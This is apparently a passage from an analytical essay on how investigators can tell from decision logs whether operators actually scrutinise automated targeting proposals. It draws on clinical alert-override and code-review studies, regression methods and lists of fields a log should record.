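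How carefully an operator checks a proposal may also depend on what came just before it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden error. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. An operator might similarly be alert just after rejecting a proposal to attack a fire engine, then relax after one sound proposal.

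### Opening the evidence

The last check is whether the operator opened the evidence that could have revealed a mistake. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, made this check for alerts about older patients' medicines after a hospital stay. Doctors opened the patient's record immediately after 208 of 616 alerts. In the other cases, the alert stayed on the screen for an average of 26 seconds, so a log of viewing times alone could have suggested that doctors had considered those cases carefully.

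Some of these doctors may have known the patient well or meant to return later. Doctors acted on another 330 of the full set of 799 alerts by the end of the next day. A weapons investigator similarly has to allow for the possibility that an operator studied the second feed before the proposal appeared.

Less time on a decision doesn't always mean less activity. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with the help of software, participants who had been made aware that the system could make errors spent about half as long at one level of the information as the control group (121 seconds against 234), though times varied a great deal within each group. They also clicked slightly more at that level and spent longer on its details. An investigator who saw only the total times might have concluded that the warning made people careless.

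Opening a piece of evidence isn't enough if it can't expose the error. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in 71 tasks with hidden errors. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

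| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the error, including two cases by another route | 28 |

If any check counted as scrutiny, 92% of these tasks would have qualified, although people fixed the error in only 39%. That count also would not have shown the improvement after people saw their first-half results, when the share of errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51% while the share of tasks with an extra check stayed at about 91%. Their checks had become better targeted, though practice may also have helped.

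*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* uses a similarly broad measure for chest X-rays, recording whether a reader zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened a card of supporting evidence. Only some participants had the card, so those participants had more actions that could count as a check. The same problem would arise when comparing a console with two feeds to one with four.

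Eye movements are not an easy substitute for these measures. Across all participants, Dissanayake and colleagues found fewer fixations per minute in tasks where people fixed the hidden error than in tasks where they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one error and missed another made more fixations per minute in the task where they fixed it. Operators differ so much in how they look at a screen that an investigator should compare each operator with their own usual behaviour.

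### Separating difficulty from workload

Suppose a third operator, C, spends 30 seconds on every proposal in quiet hours and 10 seconds in busy hours, regardless of difficulty. Most of the doubtful proposals come at night, when images are poor and the road is quiet.

| | Quiet hours, 30 seconds each | Busy hours, 10 seconds each | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful proposals | 80 | 20 | 26 seconds |
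| Other proposals | 180 | 720 | 14 seconds |

C seems to spend nearly twice as long on doubtful proposals, but the difference disappears once the investigator compares quiet hours with quiet hours and busy with busy. A regression makes this comparison for several factors at once. A simple version for decision time, T, is

log T = a + b·D + c·L + d·(D × L) + k·S

Here D is 1 for a doubtful proposal and 0 otherwise, L is 1 in busy hours and 0 in quiet ones, and S is the number of hours into the shift. Each operator gets a separate a, so the model compares each operator's decisions with that operator's other decisions. The logarithm stops a few very long decisions from dominating the result.

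The coefficient b measures the effect of difficulty in quiet hours and would be zero for C. If A took 40 seconds on doubtful proposals and 11 on others in quiet hours, or about 3.6 times as long, b would be about 1.29. The coefficient d measures how that effect changes under load. If d were −1, A would take only about 1.3 times as long on doubtful proposals in busy hours. Adding a term for D × S would test whether the effect also shrinks late in a shift.

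A second regression can use the same factors to predict whether the operator overrides a proposal. Before any adjustment, the odds of an override are about 43 times as high for A's doubtful proposals as for A's other proposals. For B the odds ratio is exactly 1. The adjusted results will be imprecise because there are so few overrides. Dividing A's 16 overrides of doubtful proposals by load and by early or late shift leaves about four in each of the four groups. Pooling operators would improve precision but would hide someone like B in a unit of people like A.

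Regression can't separate the effects of factors that always occur together. If every doubtful proposal came on a quiet night, an analyst couldn't calculate how C would have treated one during a rush.

Wang and colleagues used a regression of this kind to look for habit. They gave each doctor a habit score, H, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new H = H + α(x − H)

Here x is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65. The model compared doctors with themselves and adjusted for factors such as ward rounds, earlier exposure to alerts and the patient's condition. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

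The score is a weighted record of past dismissals, so it also rises when a doctor has the same good reason each time. A weapons unit could calculate a similar score from past approvals, but an operator who had received 50 sound proposals in a row would get a high score for correctly approving them. It would be useful to test whether a high score predicts that an operator will approve the next doubtful proposal.

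### Other explanations for the same pattern

Operator A may slow down only because the display flags low confidence. Suppose the software flagged 70 of the 100 doubtful proposals, and A spent 11 seconds on each of the other 30 and overrode none of them. A would then be responding to the flags, which is sensible but offers little protection when the software gives a wrong proposal a high confidence score. The investigator should therefore repeat the checks on the doubtful proposals that had high confidence scores.

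A may also have passed the hard cases to a commander, in which case the commander accounts for part of the 40 seconds and some of the 16 overrides. Or the second feed may load slowly at night, so that A spent much of the extra time waiting.

B's flat pattern has innocent explanations too. B may have watched each vehicle for minutes beforehand and had no doubts about the proposals that puzzled the reviewers. The console may have locked the approve button for 12 seconds. B may have trusted the software more when the image was poor. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that, on difficult tasks, people sought an automated aid's help more often and were more influenced by it. Trusting the software more on poor images is reasonable if it reads them better than B does, but dangerous if both misread the same images.

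Operators who know that investigators compare their decisions on doubtful proposals with their decisions on the rest can produce A's numbers by waiting longer whenever an image looks poor and rejecting a few of those proposals.

### What the log has to record

Most of these explanations can be tested only if the system recorded the relevant details at the time. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department in Korea, could not establish whether doctors had been right to override alerts, because the database held neither their reasons nor the outcomes.

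| What to record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Proposal number and vehicle track | To link repeated proposals and earlier viewing |
| Times of display, opening, decision, release and abort | To measure latency without the queue |
| Approval or veto mode, and any button lock | To know what a recorded time means |
| Image, label and confidence score on the screen | To judge difficulty and test for reliance on flags |
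| Feeds opened, zooming and loading times | To see whether useful evidence was available and open |
| Operator, hours into shift and others consulted | To compare operators with themselves and credit the right person |
| Proposals and alarms waiting at that moment | To separate workload from difficulty |
| Approval, rejection, modification, abort or lapse, with any reason | To count overrides consistently |
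| Later findings about the target, and marks for seeded errors | To find out which proposals were wrong |

Some of these are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Amroze and colleagues had to assemble a year of messages and remove those the doctor had already dealt with to find out how many were waiting when an alert arrived. They also created simulated patients, had a doctor open the alerts and click through the records, and looked for those actions in the log. A weapons tester could do the same in a simulator to check that "feed opened" means what an investigator thinks it means.

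The record has to continue after the first decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who dropped a prescription after an alert later ordered it again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. If an operator rejects a vehicle as a target and approves it two minutes later, an investigator likewise has to see both decisions. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital systems, recommends monitoring measures including response times, reasons for overrides and later safety.

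### Claims about operators A and B

With a complete log but no independent finding about which targets were wrong, an investigator could defend some of these claims and not others.

| Claim | Justified? |
|---|---|
| "A spent longer on doubtful proposals and overrode more of them." | Yes, for the period the log covers. |
| "A catches 80% of errors." | No. Sixteen of A's 20 overrides were of doubtful proposals, but nobody knows how many proposals were wrong. |
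| "The log contains no sign that B treated doubtful proposals differently." | Yes, if the record of opened feeds also shows no difference. |
| "B is a rubber stamp." | No. B may have examined the vehicles earlier or had better evidence than the reviewers. |
| "B approved this target without opening the second feed at this console." | Yes, if the log records every opening, including those before the proposal appeared. |
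| "A must have checked the vehicle in this particular strike." | No. A's usual behaviour doesn't establish what A did in one engagement. |
| "This unit's operators scrutinise their targets." | No, if the evidence comes only from A. B may work the next shift. |
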